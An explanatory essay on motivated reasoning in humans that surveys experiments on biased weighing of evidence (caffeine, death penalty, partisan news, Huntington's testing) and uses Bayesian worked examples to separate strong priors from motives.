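# Motivated reasoning from emotional investment in a conclusion, and the effect of ritual on weighing contrary evidence

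## What it means to give contrary evidence too little weight

Motivated reasoning is reasoning shaped by a wish to reach, or to avoid, a particular conclusion. Suppose a woman who drinks five cups of coffee a day reads a magazine article about a study linking caffeine to a serious disease in women. She takes it seriously, and she notices that the sample was small and that the participants estimated their own coffee intake. Both objections may be fair, but she would probably have overlooked the same faults if the study had found that coffee protects women from the disease. As a result, the study changes her mind less than it should.

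*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), an influential review, describes one of Kunda's own experiments, in which men and women read an article on the risks of caffeine for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, and women showed it only when the article described the health risks as serious.

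Francis Bacon complained of the same habit in 1620, writing that once the mind has settled on an opinion, it overlooks counterexamples or finds some fine distinction to dismiss them. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) opens its survey of the field with that passage, then lists studies of the effect across topics from capital punishment and gun control to veganism and the COVID-19 pandemic.

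Doubting a study is not a mistake in itself. Small samples deserve less trust than large ones, and someone with good reason to think coffee is harmless should need more than one article to change her mind. To accuse her of motivated reasoning is to claim that she gave the evidence less weight than it deserved because of the conclusion it supported.

### Accuracy goals, directional goals and the need for a justification

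Kunda divides the motives that affect reasoning into accuracy goals, where a person wants to reach the correct conclusion, whatever it is, and directional goals, where they want to reach a particular one. In her account, both work by influencing which beliefs and methods of inference a person calls up. People with an accuracy goal use the methods they think most appropriate, while people with a directional goal use those most likely to yield the conclusion they want.

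Experimenters create accuracy goals by giving subjects more reason to avoid mistakes without making any one answer more attractive, for instance by telling them that they will have to justify their judgments to other people. Subjects told this rely less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. In the studies by Philip Tetlock that Kunda reviews, the instruction helped only if subjects received it before they saw the evidence. But irrelevant details also sway people more when they expect to defend a judgment, apparently because they think harder about everything in front of them.

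The coffee drinker may sincerely want to know whether caffeine is dangerous and also want the answer to be no. Some researchers treat these two goals as opposite ends of a single scale, where more of one means less of the other. Hutmacher and colleagues argue that the goals are separate, since people often hold several goals at once, even contradictory ones. If they are right, a person's sincere wish for the truth does little to show that they weighed the evidence fairly. Kunda suspected that a strong accuracy goal could even increase the bias when a directional goal accompanies it, because people would put the extra effort into building better justifications. She noted that nobody had yet seriously tried to test this.

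Kunda also argues that people cannot simply believe what they like. Someone who wants to reach a conclusion tries to build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and accepts the conclusion only if the case seems reasonable. Kunda borrows the phrase "illusion of objectivity" to describe the result. The reasoning feels fair to the person because she does not notice that she has consulted only part of what she knows, or that she would have consulted a different part if she had wanted the opposite conclusion.

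A study by Kunda and William Klein shows that people who want to reach a conclusion may discount the evidence against it, but don't dismiss that evidence without a good enough reason. Subjects expected to play a history trivia game with a man who would be either their partner or their opponent, and first saw him get a perfect score on sample questions. Future partners rated his knowledge of history higher than future opponents did. Future opponents also thought that luck played a larger part in the game and that the average student was better at it, which made his perfect score look less impressive. But even they rated him above average. Thomas Gilovich found something similar in sports fans. After a loss, a fluke in the game restored fans' faith in their team, but without a fluke to blame, their faith fell.

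People who give contrary evidence too little weight usually still give it some. Outright refusal to accept any of it is easy to spot and, on Kunda's account, uncommon. It is much harder to catch someone who always gives each piece slightly less weight than it deserves and has a respectable reason every time.

### Wanting an outcome and being attached to a conclusion

Kunda defines motivation as any wish or preference that concerns the outcome of a reasoning task. That outcome is a conclusion, and a preference about conclusions can differ from a preference about events. The coffee drinker has both preferences, since she wants coffee to be harmless and wants to be able to conclude that it is. Judging an event more likely because one wants it, or less likely because one fears it, is usually called wishful thinking. Experimenters have looked for it using methods as simple as bets on marked cards.

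Attachment is emotional investment in a conclusion being true, and it can exist even when the conclusion is bad news. For example, an engineer might spend fifteen years warning that the dam above her town will fail. Her family lives below it and she dreads the day, but the warning made her reputation, her closest friends campaign beside her, and the work gives her life much of its purpose. If an inspection then finds the dam sound, the result is excellent news for the town but threatens much of what she has built. She therefore has a strong incentive to look for reasons to doubt the inspection, such as who paid for it.

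Wishful thinking would lower the engineer's estimate of the chance of a collapse, and attachment to her conclusion would raise it. Her situation alone does not show which effect is stronger, or whether either has influenced her at all. So "nobody would want to believe something so terrible" does not refute a charge of motivated reasoning, and "she has built a career on it" does not prove one. The engineer who certified the dam twenty years ago is in a simpler position, since his hopes and his reputation both favour the same answer. That gives an observer more reason to check his reasoning, though he may still be right.

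An experiment by Aiden Gregg and colleagues at the University of Southampton comes close to testing whether attachment can bias a judgment when the person has no stake in the outcome. Jarrett (2017) reports in *Psychologists uncover a new self-serving bias* that they asked hundreds of people to imagine a planet with two species, the Niffites and the Luppites. Some participants were asked to imagine that they had a theory that the Niffites preyed on the Luppites. Others were told that the theory belonged to someone called Alex, or to nobody in particular. Everyone then received seven facts one at a time and, after each, rated how likely the theory was to be true. The early facts mildly favoured the theory (Niffites are bigger), and the last few counted strongly against it (observers had seen Luppites eating dead Niffites). People who had imagined the theory as their own held on to it longer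 as the evidence against it came in.

Nobody has a reason to hope that Niffites eat Luppites, so wishful thinking about the outcome is a poor explanation. Merely labelling the theory as the person's own was enough to produce the effect. The effect was small. Improbable Research's *Introducing the SPOT effect* (2016) quotes the experimenters' figures, which put the gap between "my theory" and the comparison groups at 0.23 to 0.34 of a standard deviation. Fifteen years of work and friendship might well attach a person to a claim more strongly than a sentence in a questionnaire does, but an experiment lasting a few minutes cannot measure how much more.

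Hutmacher and colleagues think that a view's link to the self may generally matter most. On the reading they favour, a coffee drinker resists the article on caffeine more because drinking coffee is part of how she sees herself than because the article spoils her pleasure in it. The more central a view is to someone's identity, the more motivated reasoning a challenge to it should then produce. They leave the point open because similar biases appear in abstract learning tasks unrelated to identity. Kunda adds that giving up a long-held belief may be unpleasant whatever the belief is about.

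### How large is the discount?

To say that someone gave evidence too little weight, one needs a standard for the right weight. Probability theory supplies it in Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The prior is the probability that a person gives a claim before seeing a piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. The rule is then a single multiplication:

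posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Juslin, Nilsson and colleagues (2011) use a medical test to illustrate how much evidence should change a belief. Two per cent of a population have a disease. The test is positive for 96% of those who have it and 8% of those who do not, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 96/8, or 12. Multiplying the prior odds of 2 to 98 by 12 gives new odds of 24 to 98, or about a 20% probability that a person who tests positive has the disease.

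If the patient does not want the diagnosis, she can accept the result but decide that the test is less reliable than the doctor thinks. This moves the likelihood ratio from 12 towards 1, where a result carries no information. Subjects did something similar in two experiments that Kunda reviews. Those told they had a (fictitious) enzyme deficiency rated the test for it as less accurate than those told they were healthy. Kunda points out that subjects who already expected to be healthy might have doubted the test for that reason alone.

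A simple way to express such a discount is to raise the likelihood ratio to a power w between 0 and 1:

posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)^w

The person gives the evidence its full weight at w = 1 and ignores it at w = 0. At w = 1/2, she needs two such pieces of evidence to move as far as one should have moved her. The discount is the share of the proper weight that she leaves out, which is one half in this case.

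Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 50%, and the evidence against it has a likelihood ratio of 1/4. At full weight, the evidence lowers the odds from 1 to 1/4 and the probability to 20%. At w = 1/2, it lowers the odds only to 1/2, the square root of 1/4, and the probability to 33%. The difference of 13 percentage points looks small, and a friend who heard her say "33%" would think she had taken the evidence into account.

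Discounting evidence causes bias when it applies to one side only. Suppose a person counts every favourable item, with a likelihood ratio of 4, in full, and every unfavourable item, with a ratio of 1/4, at half weight, which turns the 1/4 into 1/2. One of each should cancel out, since 4 × 1/4 = 1, but for her they multiply to 4 × 1/2 = 2, so each balanced pair doubles her odds. Her probability goes from 50% to 67% after one pair, then to 80%, 89% and 94%. After five pairs she is 97% sure of a claim on which the evidence as a whole is neutral, even though she ignored none of it.

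The same arithmetic shows the limit of this kind of bias. If the claim is false and the items are independent, ratios of 4 and 1/4 mean that about eight in ten items will be unfavourable. The table gives the probability that different readers would reach from a prior of 50%.

| Weight on favourable items | Weight on unfavourable items | After five of each | After two favourable and eight unfavourable |
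|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.02% |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 50% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 1/2 | 97% | 6% |
| 1 | 1/4 | 99% | 50% |

A reader who gives all evidence half its proper weight changes her mind slowly but favors neither side. If she halves the weight of only the unwelcome evidence, she goes badly wrong when the evidence is mixed, but still reaches the right conclusion, late, when it is lopsided. At a weight of 1/4 she never reaches it, and below that she would grow more confident in a false claim as evidence against it accumulated. Moderate discounts therefore cause most of their errors on questions where the evidence is mixed and arrives slowly.

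All this is an illustration, not a measured law, and real people do not have a fixed w. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, argue that people mostly know in which direction to revise a belief but are unsure how far to go, so they move too much on weak evidence (a w above 1) and too little on strong evidence. They tested the idea in laboratory tasks and in betting and financial markets. If that is the normal pattern, we can infer little about motive from a person's muted response to one strong piece of contrary evidence. We would need to compare it with the same person's response to an equally strong piece of supporting evidence.

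Möbius, Niederle and colleagues (2011) made such a comparison in *Managing Self-Confidence*, tracking what 656 undergraduates believed about their own rank on an IQ test as they received feedback that was accurate only some of the time. The students changed their beliefs too little after both good and bad news, and gave good news more weight than bad. Both biases were much weaker in a parallel experiment in which the students' egos were not at stake. *Belief updating* tested the same question with purely financial news and did not find that good news got more weight. Its subjects came close to Bayes' rule on average, though individuals varied a great deal. Experimenters have thus found unequal weighting in some settings but not in others. The 97% in the example depends entirely on the numbers chosen for it.

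### What counts as a ritual

People usually share the conclusions that matter most to them with others, and some of their meetings include ritual, a repeated symbolic act, usually performed in a group, that is meant to move those who take part. *The Psychology of Rituals* (Hobson, Schroeder and Risen, 2018) defines ritual more technically as a fixed sequence of rigid, formal and repetitive actions that belongs to a larger system of symbols and meaning and contains elements with no direct practical purpose. A habit may look the same from outside, but it lacks the symbolic meaning. Laying the table for a Passover Seder is a ritual under this definition because certain items must stand in precise places for use at set moments of the evening, whereas any arrangement will do for an ordinary dinner so long as people can eat.

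In their account, rituals regulate emotions, readiness to perform, and social connection. They don't list accurate belief, but some of the effects they describe could influence it. Ritual can make a person feel closer to a group, and taking part can credibly signal loyalty. If the group is centred on a conclusion, a member may then have more to lose by doubting it. But they also describe rituals that calm anxiety, and a calmer person may find it easier to look at bad news.

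*Ingredients of 'Rituals' and Their Cognitive Underpinnings* separates four mechanisms, including scripted action and signals of group membership, and finds each of them in only some of the practices that people call rituals. A result about one ritual may therefore not hold for another. LessWrong, an online forum devoted to reasoning well, warns its members that many rituals affect cognition and call for care, although some members have created their own rituals, such as the Secular Solstice, a winter gathering.

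The two questions, for a single person or a community, are whether attachment to a conclusion causes people to discount the evidence against it, and whether ritual built around the conclusion increases that discount. For both answers to be yes, attachment would have to lower w in the formula for unwelcome evidence relative to welcome evidence of the same strength, and ritual would have to lower it further. A ceremony would not have increased the discount if it left people more confident, more devoted or more moved but they still weighed new evidence exactly as before.

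## How to tell a motivated judgement from a strong prior

The best-known evidence that people discount unwelcome findings comes from an experiment on the death penalty. For *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper recruited 48 undergraduates, half of whom supported capital punishment and half of whom opposed it. They showed each student two studies they had invented, one concluding that capital punishment deters murder and the other that it doesn't.

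Guess and Coppock (2020) describe the procedure in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*. The experimenters picked the 48 from a pool of 151 Stanford students because their answers to an earlier survey showed strong and consistent views. Each student read a card with the result of one study and said how far it had changed their mind. They then read about the study's method and the criticisms of it, rated how well the researchers had conducted it and how convincing it was, and again reported any change of mind, before doing the same with the other study. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states. The experimenters varied which method went with which conclusion, so neither side always had the better method.

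The students gave these average ratings, on a scale from −8 to 8:

| | Supporters of the death penalty | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How well conducted: study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| How well conducted: study finding none | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| How convincing: study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing: study finding none | −1.8 | 0.1 |

Both groups preferred the study that agreed with them. After reading everything, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it. Lord and colleagues concluded that showing the same mixed evidence to both sides of a dispute may increase their disagreement.

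The finding that people rate evidence in a biased way has held up better than the finding that mixed evidence polarizes them. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies and again found biased ratings, and subjects' own reports of how their attitudes had changed showed polarization on capital punishment. But people may be poor judges of how much they have changed. Guess and Coppock say that no replication has found polarization when researchers compared attitudes measured before and after the evidence. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that people do shift from a moderate position to a more extreme one after reading mixed evidence, but infrequently.

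Guess and Coppock also repeated the original procedure with 118 people online and got nearly the same ratings. They object mainly that Lord and colleagues showed everyone the same mixture of evidence, and so had no control group. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to read different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence, both sides moved towards the evidence. Conservatives leaned towards the death penalty, yet each study that found no deterrence lowered their belief in deterrence by about 0.5 on a seven-point scale. Liberals leaned against it, and each study that found deterrence raised their belief by about 0.3.

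So people grade unwelcome studies harshly but still learn something from them. It is still unclear whether the harsh grades show motivated reasoning.

### Why a strong prior can look like a motive

If a bathroom scale reads 20 kilos when a grown man steps on it, he concludes that the scale is broken, whether he wants to be lighter or heavier. Similarly, a student with good reason to think that executions deter murder has some reason to suspect a study that finds they don't.

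Suppose a sound study of deterrence gets the right answer 80% of the time, while a flawed one is right only 50% of the time. Someone who is certain that a study is sound should give its result a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that it is flawed should expect it to be right 65% of the time, which lowers the likelihood ratio to 0.65/0.35, or about 1.9. Doubt about a study's quality can therefore remove more than half of the evidence's weight without any motivated reasoning.

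Suppose Anna and Ben both read the study. Both start out giving it an even chance of being sound, but Anna is 90% sure that the death penalty deters murder and Ben is only 10% sure. The study finds no deterrence. Anna would expect that result from a sound study only 26% of the time (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), and from a flawed one 50% of the time. After seeing it, she should put the chance that the study is sound at 0.26/(0.26 + 0.50), or 34%. The same calculation gives 60% for Ben. Neither of them cares about the answer, but they judge the same study very differently, much as the Stanford students did.

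Their views on the death penalty itself should still move in the same direction. Anna's probability falls from 90% to 83% and Ben's from 10% to 6%. If they then read an equally good study with the opposite result, both return to where they started. A strong prior can therefore explain the biased ratings, but in this simple case it cannot explain why two people move further apart.

Druckman and McGrath (2018) set a stricter standard in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*. They hold that someone with an accuracy goal may trust scientists more or less than other people do, but judges the quality of a climate report independently of her existing beliefs about the climate. Anna and Ben would both fail that standard, although they only applied Bayes' rule to a study whose quality they were unsure about. The standard is more reasonable when a reader can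 check the method directly, because the result then adds little to what she knows about the study's quality.

Druckman and McGrath's main point is that motivated reasoning and strong priors often predict the same behaviour. A climate sceptic might reject a scientific report and accept an article about the "great climate hoax" because he wants to remain a sceptic, or because he distrusts scientists and trusts the newspaper. People tend to trust sources that share their views, so it is hard to tell which is happening. Druckman and McGrath conclude that there was little clear evidence either way about motivated reasoning on climate change. They add that the distinction matters to anyone who hopes to persuade the sceptic. If the problem is trust, a messenger he finds credible might succeed, but if he is defending a conclusion, someone would have to change his motive for defending it.

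#### Can it be rational to move further apart?

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, argue that people whose beliefs move in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence may be reasoning correctly. This can happen when they disagree about something else that affects what the evidence means.

Suppose an inspector reports that a dam is sound. One resident thinks the dam has a 20% chance of failing, and believes that a clean report is four times as likely if the dam is sound. He should lower his estimate to 6%. His neighbour thinks the chance of failure is 80%. She believes that the owners bribe inspectors when they have something to hide, and that honest inspectors always find some fault. In her view, a clean report is one and a half times as likely if the dam is failing, so she should raise her estimate to 86%.

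In an earlier paper, *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, the same researchers simulated a range of Bayesian models and found polarization relatively common among them. Jern and colleagues also ran a new experiment, in which people tended to revise their beliefs in the directions that the theory predicted. Druckman and McGrath describe a similar possibility in politics. It makes sense for a listener to do the opposite of what a speaker advises if she thinks he is knowledgeable but has interests opposed to hers. This might explain why, in an experiment they discuss where Republicans each read one of eight messages urging government action on climate change, three of the messages made them less supportive.

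This defence does not explain where the belief about bribery came from. If the neighbour saw payments to inspectors before the report appeared, she has a good reason to read it as she does. But if she first thought of bribery when the clean report arrived, she may have been looking for an excuse.

Dorst, in *Rational Polarization*, points out another limit. On standard Bayesian assumptions, polarization that people can predict is always irrational, whatever their background beliefs. These assumptions require a person's present probability to equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Before Anna reads her study, she should expect a 62% chance that it will support deterrence and raise her to 94%, and a 38% chance that it will lower her to 83%. The weighted average is 90%, which is where she started. If she expects the study to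 leave her more confident on average, she is being irrational by this standard. Dorst thinks predictable polarization can be rational, but he has to reject the standard assumptions to defend that view.

### Experiments that try to separate them

In a 2013 experiment described in *Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020), Dan Kahan of Yale Law School tried to isolate the effect of politics by reversing a result and keeping everything else the same. He gave Americans a short test of reflective thinking, and told some that people who accept climate change score higher on it and others that sceptics do. People on the left thought the test more valid when told that those who accept climate change score higher, and people on the right when told that sceptics do. The disagreement was greatest among those who had scored highest.

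Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues used the same approach in their study of "motivated numeracy", which asked people to interpret a table of figures on gun control. In an invented example, crime fell in 220 of 300 cities that banned concealed handguns and in 110 of 130 cities that didn't. Crime fell in a smaller share of the cities with a ban (73%) than of those without one (85%), though the larger count of 220 makes the ban look successful. Swapping the labels reverses the conclusion without changing the arithmetic. A person without a motive, asked only what the table shows, should do equally well with either version. In the experiment, people's politics affected their answers, and the gap between left and right was widest among the people best with numbers.

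Tappin and colleagues list several other experiments of this kind in which the most sophisticated partisans disagreed most, including a 2019 one by Nurse and Grant. They note a 2018 study by Lind and colleagues as an exception. But they think the design itself is flawed, because reversing a result so that it offends someone's politics usually also makes it contradict what she already believes about the facts. Someone who expects gun bans to reduce crime may check her sums again when the table shows the opposite, even if she has no political motive.

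Tappin and colleagues therefore measured beliefs directly and compared them with Bayes' rule. In their first study, 501 Americans judged how likely it was that each of 16 political statements was true. Half would help the Democrats if true, and half would help the Republicans. After each judgement, subjects saw the word TRUE or FALSE, knowing the signal was right two times in three. That gives a likelihood ratio of 2, so someone without a motive should double her odds after TRUE and halve them after FALSE, whichever party benefits. Across two studies, more analytic people ended up closer to that standard and showed little sign of being more politically biased than others.

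This is evidence against the idea that clever people are especially prone to motivated reasoning about politics, but it does not show whether people in general are free of it. The result may also depend on subjects having received a single word instead of an argument, since a single word gives a clever person little to argue against.

Tappin and colleagues give another reason to measure beliefs as well as ratings. In Kunda's caffeine experiment, the heavy coffee drinkers who doubted the research still substantially raised their estimates of their own risk of the disease. Their ratings alone would have made them seem much more stubborn than they were.

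#### News that carries no information

In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2022) designed an experiment to remove the influence of subjects' priors. He asked roughly 1,000 Americans factual questions with numerical answers on topics such as crime, refugees and gun reform. For each question, subjects gave a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying the true answer was higher, or lower, than their number. The message came either from a source that always told the truth or from one that always lied, and subjects had to judge which.

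A person without a motive would learn nothing about the source from hearing "higher". She thinks the answer is as likely to be above her number as below it, so a truthful source and a lying source are equally likely to say "higher", and the likelihood ratio is 1. Her number already reflects her views on guns, however strong they are.

On political topics, Thaler's subjects judged messages that suited their party 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't. The effect was clear on eight of the nine topics and larger among stronger partisans. Ratings of messages on neutral topics fell in between. The worthless messages also shifted people's beliefs about the topics, more often away from the average view than towards it. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new subjects and got the same main results.

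The discount formula in the previous section cannot produce this effect, because 1 raised to any power is still 1. Thaler instead proposes that people treat their wishes as though they were extra evidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio × motive factor

The motive factor is above 1 when a message says what the person wants to believe and below 1 when it says the opposite. If the 9-point gap ran from 45.5% to 54.5%, for example, a welcome message would have a motive factor of about 1.2. That is weak compared with a study with a likelihood ratio of 4, but the effect could add up if someone read such messages every day.

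The design depends on people giving an honest middle estimate. If a subject thought the answer was probably higher than the number she gave, the word "higher" would be informative after all. Thaler tested for this and concluded that it was unlikely to explain his results.

#### Learning which side to take before the evidence, or after it

Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, used a different property of Bayes' rule. Multiplying by two likelihood ratios gives the same answer in either order, so someone given the same information should reach the same belief whatever order it came in. But if learning which side she is on affects how she reads everything that follows, her final belief should depend on whether she learns it first or last.

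In their first experiment, 1,500 Americans judged six real ballot propositions, each with supporters and opponents in both parties. Subjects saw which politicians backed a proposition and read a reason for or against it, in random order. People were about 12 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for a proposition after learning that their own party's politicians supported it and the other party's opposed it than after learning the reverse. Someone who thinks her party usually backs good policies should take its endorsement as evidence, so this difference doesn't by itself show partisan bias. The endorsement had no more influence when it came before the reason than when it came after. Little and Nunnari could rule out an order effect much larger than one point, and they found no sign that people remembered the convenient reasons better.

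They then ran a second experiment without party labels. Another 1,500 people wrote arguments about three propositions and earned a bonus if theirs were more persuasive than someone else's. The experimenters chose at random which side each person would argue. Everyone read four pieces of information, but some learned their side before reading and others only afterwards. Among those who learned it afterwards, people who argued for a proposition ended up about 7 points more likely to support it than people who argued against it. The gap was nearly 12 points among those who knew their side from the start.

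The extra 4.7 points are good evidence of motivated reasoning, because people were randomly assigned what to argue for. Those who knew they would argue for a proposition grew more favourable to it while they were still reading, and this shift seems to account for about half of the order effect. Little and Nunnari admit that order can affect memory for reasons unrelated to motive. But the party endorsements in the first experiment also came either first or last, and their order made no difference.

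Little and Nunnari suggest that arguing for a side may matter more than belonging to one, in which case activists and politicians would be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters. Thaler's results make it hard to conclude that party loyalty has no effect. His questions were about contested political facts, whereas Little and Nunnari chose propositions with no strong link to either party, which gave subjects less reason to defend them. Their method would also miss some kinds of attachment, because it depends on showing subjects the evidence before they acquire a motive. An experimenter can't do that with someone who has already campaigned on an issue for twenty years.

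#### When the evidence is strong

Onishi (2026), in *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?*, studied partisans outside the laboratory, using the "Partygate" scandal over gatherings that British government staff held during COVID-19 restrictions. A damaging video came out unexpectedly during a nationally representative survey, so Onishi could compare answers given before and after its release. The governing party's supporters became more critical of its handling of the pandemic, liked it less and were less likely to say they would vote for it. Independents reacted similarly. Opposition supporters hardly changed, probably because their opinion of the government was already so low.

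Onishi argues that partisans have little room for motivated reasoning when the evidence of serious misconduct is clear and there is no doubt about who is responsible. The case shows that loyal supporters gave the video some weight, but showing that they gave it enough would require comparing their response with how they reacted to equally strong evidence in the government's favour.

### A model that allows for both explanations

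A person can have both a strong prior and a motive. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) compared the two as sources of partisan bias in judging misinformation, and their findings suggest that the bias is not just a matter of who has the facts, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*

*Bayes or Pascal?* (Rigoli, 2026) presents a model that includes both strong priors and motivated judgement. The title refers to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because of what one stands to gain or lose. In the model, the mind first uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each hypothesis is. It then weighs what the person would gain or lose by accepting each one, if it were true and if it were false, and adopts the belief with the highest expected value. This happens unconsciously, so the person experiences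 only the resulting belief.

Suppose an oil executive is deciding whether the climate is changing dramatically or climate change is a hoax. In one of Rigoli's examples, a major hurricane has a 70% chance of occurring in a given year if the climate is changing and a 40% chance if it isn't, a likelihood ratio of 1.75. Say that accepting climate change is worth 2 to the executive whether or not it is true, while accepting the hoax theory is worth 8 if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. If he thinks there is a 70% chance that the climate is changing, believing in the hoax has an expected value of 0.3 × 8, or 2.4. That is more than 2, so he believes in the hoax. He would accept climate change only if he thought its probability was above 75%.

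He differs from a farmer who has no stake in the answer and believes whatever is more probable, but who starts out more sceptical. The table shows the probability each assigns to climate change after successive years with a hurricane, if each year counts as independent evidence.

| Years with a hurricane | Farmer's probability | Farmer believes | Executive's probability | Executive believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
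| 0 | 29% | Hoax | 57% | Hoax |
| 1 | 41% | Hoax | 70% | Hoax |
| 2 | 55% | Climate change | 80% | Climate change |

The farmer has a strong prior and the executive has a motive, but both keep their belief after one hurricane and abandon it after two. They would give identical answers if asked each year what they believed. In this model, as with Onishi's partisans, strong enough evidence can overcome a motive.

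One way to tell them apart would be to change what they stand to gain, for example by offering each a reward worth 2 for being right. After one hurricane, the value of accepting climate change would then rise to 3.4 for the executive and the value of accepting the hoax theory to 3.0, so he would change his mind, while the farmer would not. In practice this could mislead, since a person may say whatever he thinks will win the money without believing it.

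Rigoli presents the model as a way to clarify the theory, not as proof of how much motives matter. Nobody can observe the values directly, so a researcher could choose them to fit almost any belief. In Kunda's account, a motive affects which facts and rules of inference people call to mind, whereas Rigoli's executive estimates the probabilities fairly and goes wrong only when he settles on a belief.

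### Tests for a real case

The easiest test is for a reader to take a study she dislikes and ask whether she would grade it the same if the same method had produced the opposite result. If a sample of 40 people seems far too small to her but would have seemed acceptable with a welcome result, she has probably been unfair.

Anna's overall grade for the study may still depend on its result for good reasons. Even without a motive, she should think the study 34% likely to be sound if it finds no deterrence and 60% likely if it finds deterrence. Asking about particular faults is therefore better, since a sample of 40 is equally small whatever the result. People may also be wrong about how they would have reacted to a different result. For a community, it helps to look up what members said about an earlier study with a similar method and a conclusion they liked, though two real studies always differ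 in more than their results.

An objection that first appears after an unwelcome result is also suspicious. For example, a group might reject a survey because it was conducted online, when no one in the group distrusted online surveys before it came out. But a surprising result is a good reason to look harder, and an objection may be valid even if it comes late. A stronger sign of motivated judgement is that the group never applies its new standard to online surveys that support its view.

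A reader can adapt Thaler's experiment to any question with a numerical answer. She writes down a number she thinks is equally likely to be too high or too low, then imagines one stranger telling her the truth is higher and another telling her it is lower. If she finds one stranger more believable, either she has a motive or her number was not her middle estimate. She can find out which by asking whether she would be equally happy to bet on either side of the number.

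Dorst's point about predictable changes suggests another exercise. Before reading a new study, she can write down how confident she is, how likely each result seems, and how confident each result would make her. If nearly every result she can imagine would make her more confident, she isn't treating the study as a real test. Even in a real test, someone who is 90% confident should usually expect a small rise, balanced by a less likely but larger fall. If she is right, her confidence may well keep rising for years, so a long run of increases doesn't prove that her judgement is motivated.

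Little and Nunnari's second experiment gives a reason to ask whether someone took on the job of defending a position before or after studying the evidence. An observer can sometimes compare advocates with people who read the same material before they had a side. This comparison can mislead because people outside a laboratory choose their sides. Those who joined a campaign after studying the evidence may have joined because the evidence convinced them, and those who stayed away may know less.

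Someone could pass all of these tests and still have a prior distorted by years of motivated reasoning. Little and Nunnari note that if a motive affects only a person's prior, it is nearly impossible to detect from how she responds to new information. They consider this less of a problem in the long term, because enough shared evidence should eventually lead people with different priors to similar conclusions. But where new evidence is scarce, the only option is to examine how she arrived at her prior.

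## Where attachment acts: search, scrutiny, stopping and memory

To examine how a person arrived at her prior, one has to retrace how she handled earlier evidence. She may never have looked for unwelcome evidence, or she may have checked it more harshly than the rest, stopped searching when it was convenient, or forgotten what she found. Experimenters have reported all four habits, though some of the best-known results can be explained without a wish to believe anything.

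### Not looking

Huntington's disease is an inherited brain disorder that usually begins between the ages of 30 and 50. It causes involuntary movements, loss of mental ability and psychiatric problems, has no cure, and leads to death about 20 years after it starts. Anyone with an affected parent has a 50% chance of carrying the gene for it, and since 1993 a blood test has been able to show for certain whether they carry it. Few people take the test, even though the laboratory work costs $200 to $300 and the result matters for deciding when to have children or retire.

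*Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) used records of 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who were at risk and had not taken the test when they joined the study. Over ten years, about 7% took it, and only about 5% took it before showing any signs of the disease. At regular visits, each person estimated their own chance of carrying the gene. A clinician also examined them and noted how likely it was that the disease had begun, but did not share this assessment with them.

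People with few signs put their risk at about 40% on average, not far below the correct figure of 50%. The average estimate rose to only 52% among people whose clinician was at least 99% sure they had the disease, and 11% of this group said there was no chance that they carried the gene. The odds implied by these averages rose by a factor of about 1.6 when they should have risen about a hundredfold, which gives a w of about 0.1 in the discount formula. This figure is rough because it treats a varied group as one person and because people could go only by the symptoms they had noticed.

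Their behaviour matched their estimates. People who knew they carried the gene were more than twice as likely to retire as people who knew they did not, and they made more major changes to their finances. Untested people mostly behaved like those who knew they did not carry it, even when their symptoms implied a risk above 90%.

Oster and colleagues explain this with a model in which people get pleasure or pain from anticipating the future as well as from the future itself. An untested person can hold a comforting belief, but she has to plan her life around it. Suppose being healthy is worth 1, being ill is worth 0, and planning for the wrong one subtracts 0.5. Suppose also that anticipating an outcome counts for 0.6 as much as the outcome itself. A woman with a 50% risk who skips the test and believes she is healthy gets 0.6 from anticipation. What follows is equally likely to be worth 1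 or −0.5, an average of 0.25, so her total is 0.85. If she takes the test, her total is equally likely to be 1.6 or 0, an average of 0.8. She is slightly better off not knowing, even if the test is free. If anticipation counted for only 0.2, the totals would be 0.45 without the test and 0.6 with it, so she would be better off taking it.

In this model, avoiding the test can be a sensible choice, but the woman's estimate of her risk is still wrong and would mislead anyone who relied on it.

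Oster and colleagues found that people were more likely, not less, to take the test as the likely answer got worse. People were most likely to take it when the clinician saw the clearest signs, and often did so after their symptoms had grown worse. This is consistent with the model, because planning for a healthy old age becomes a more serious mistake as the risk rises.

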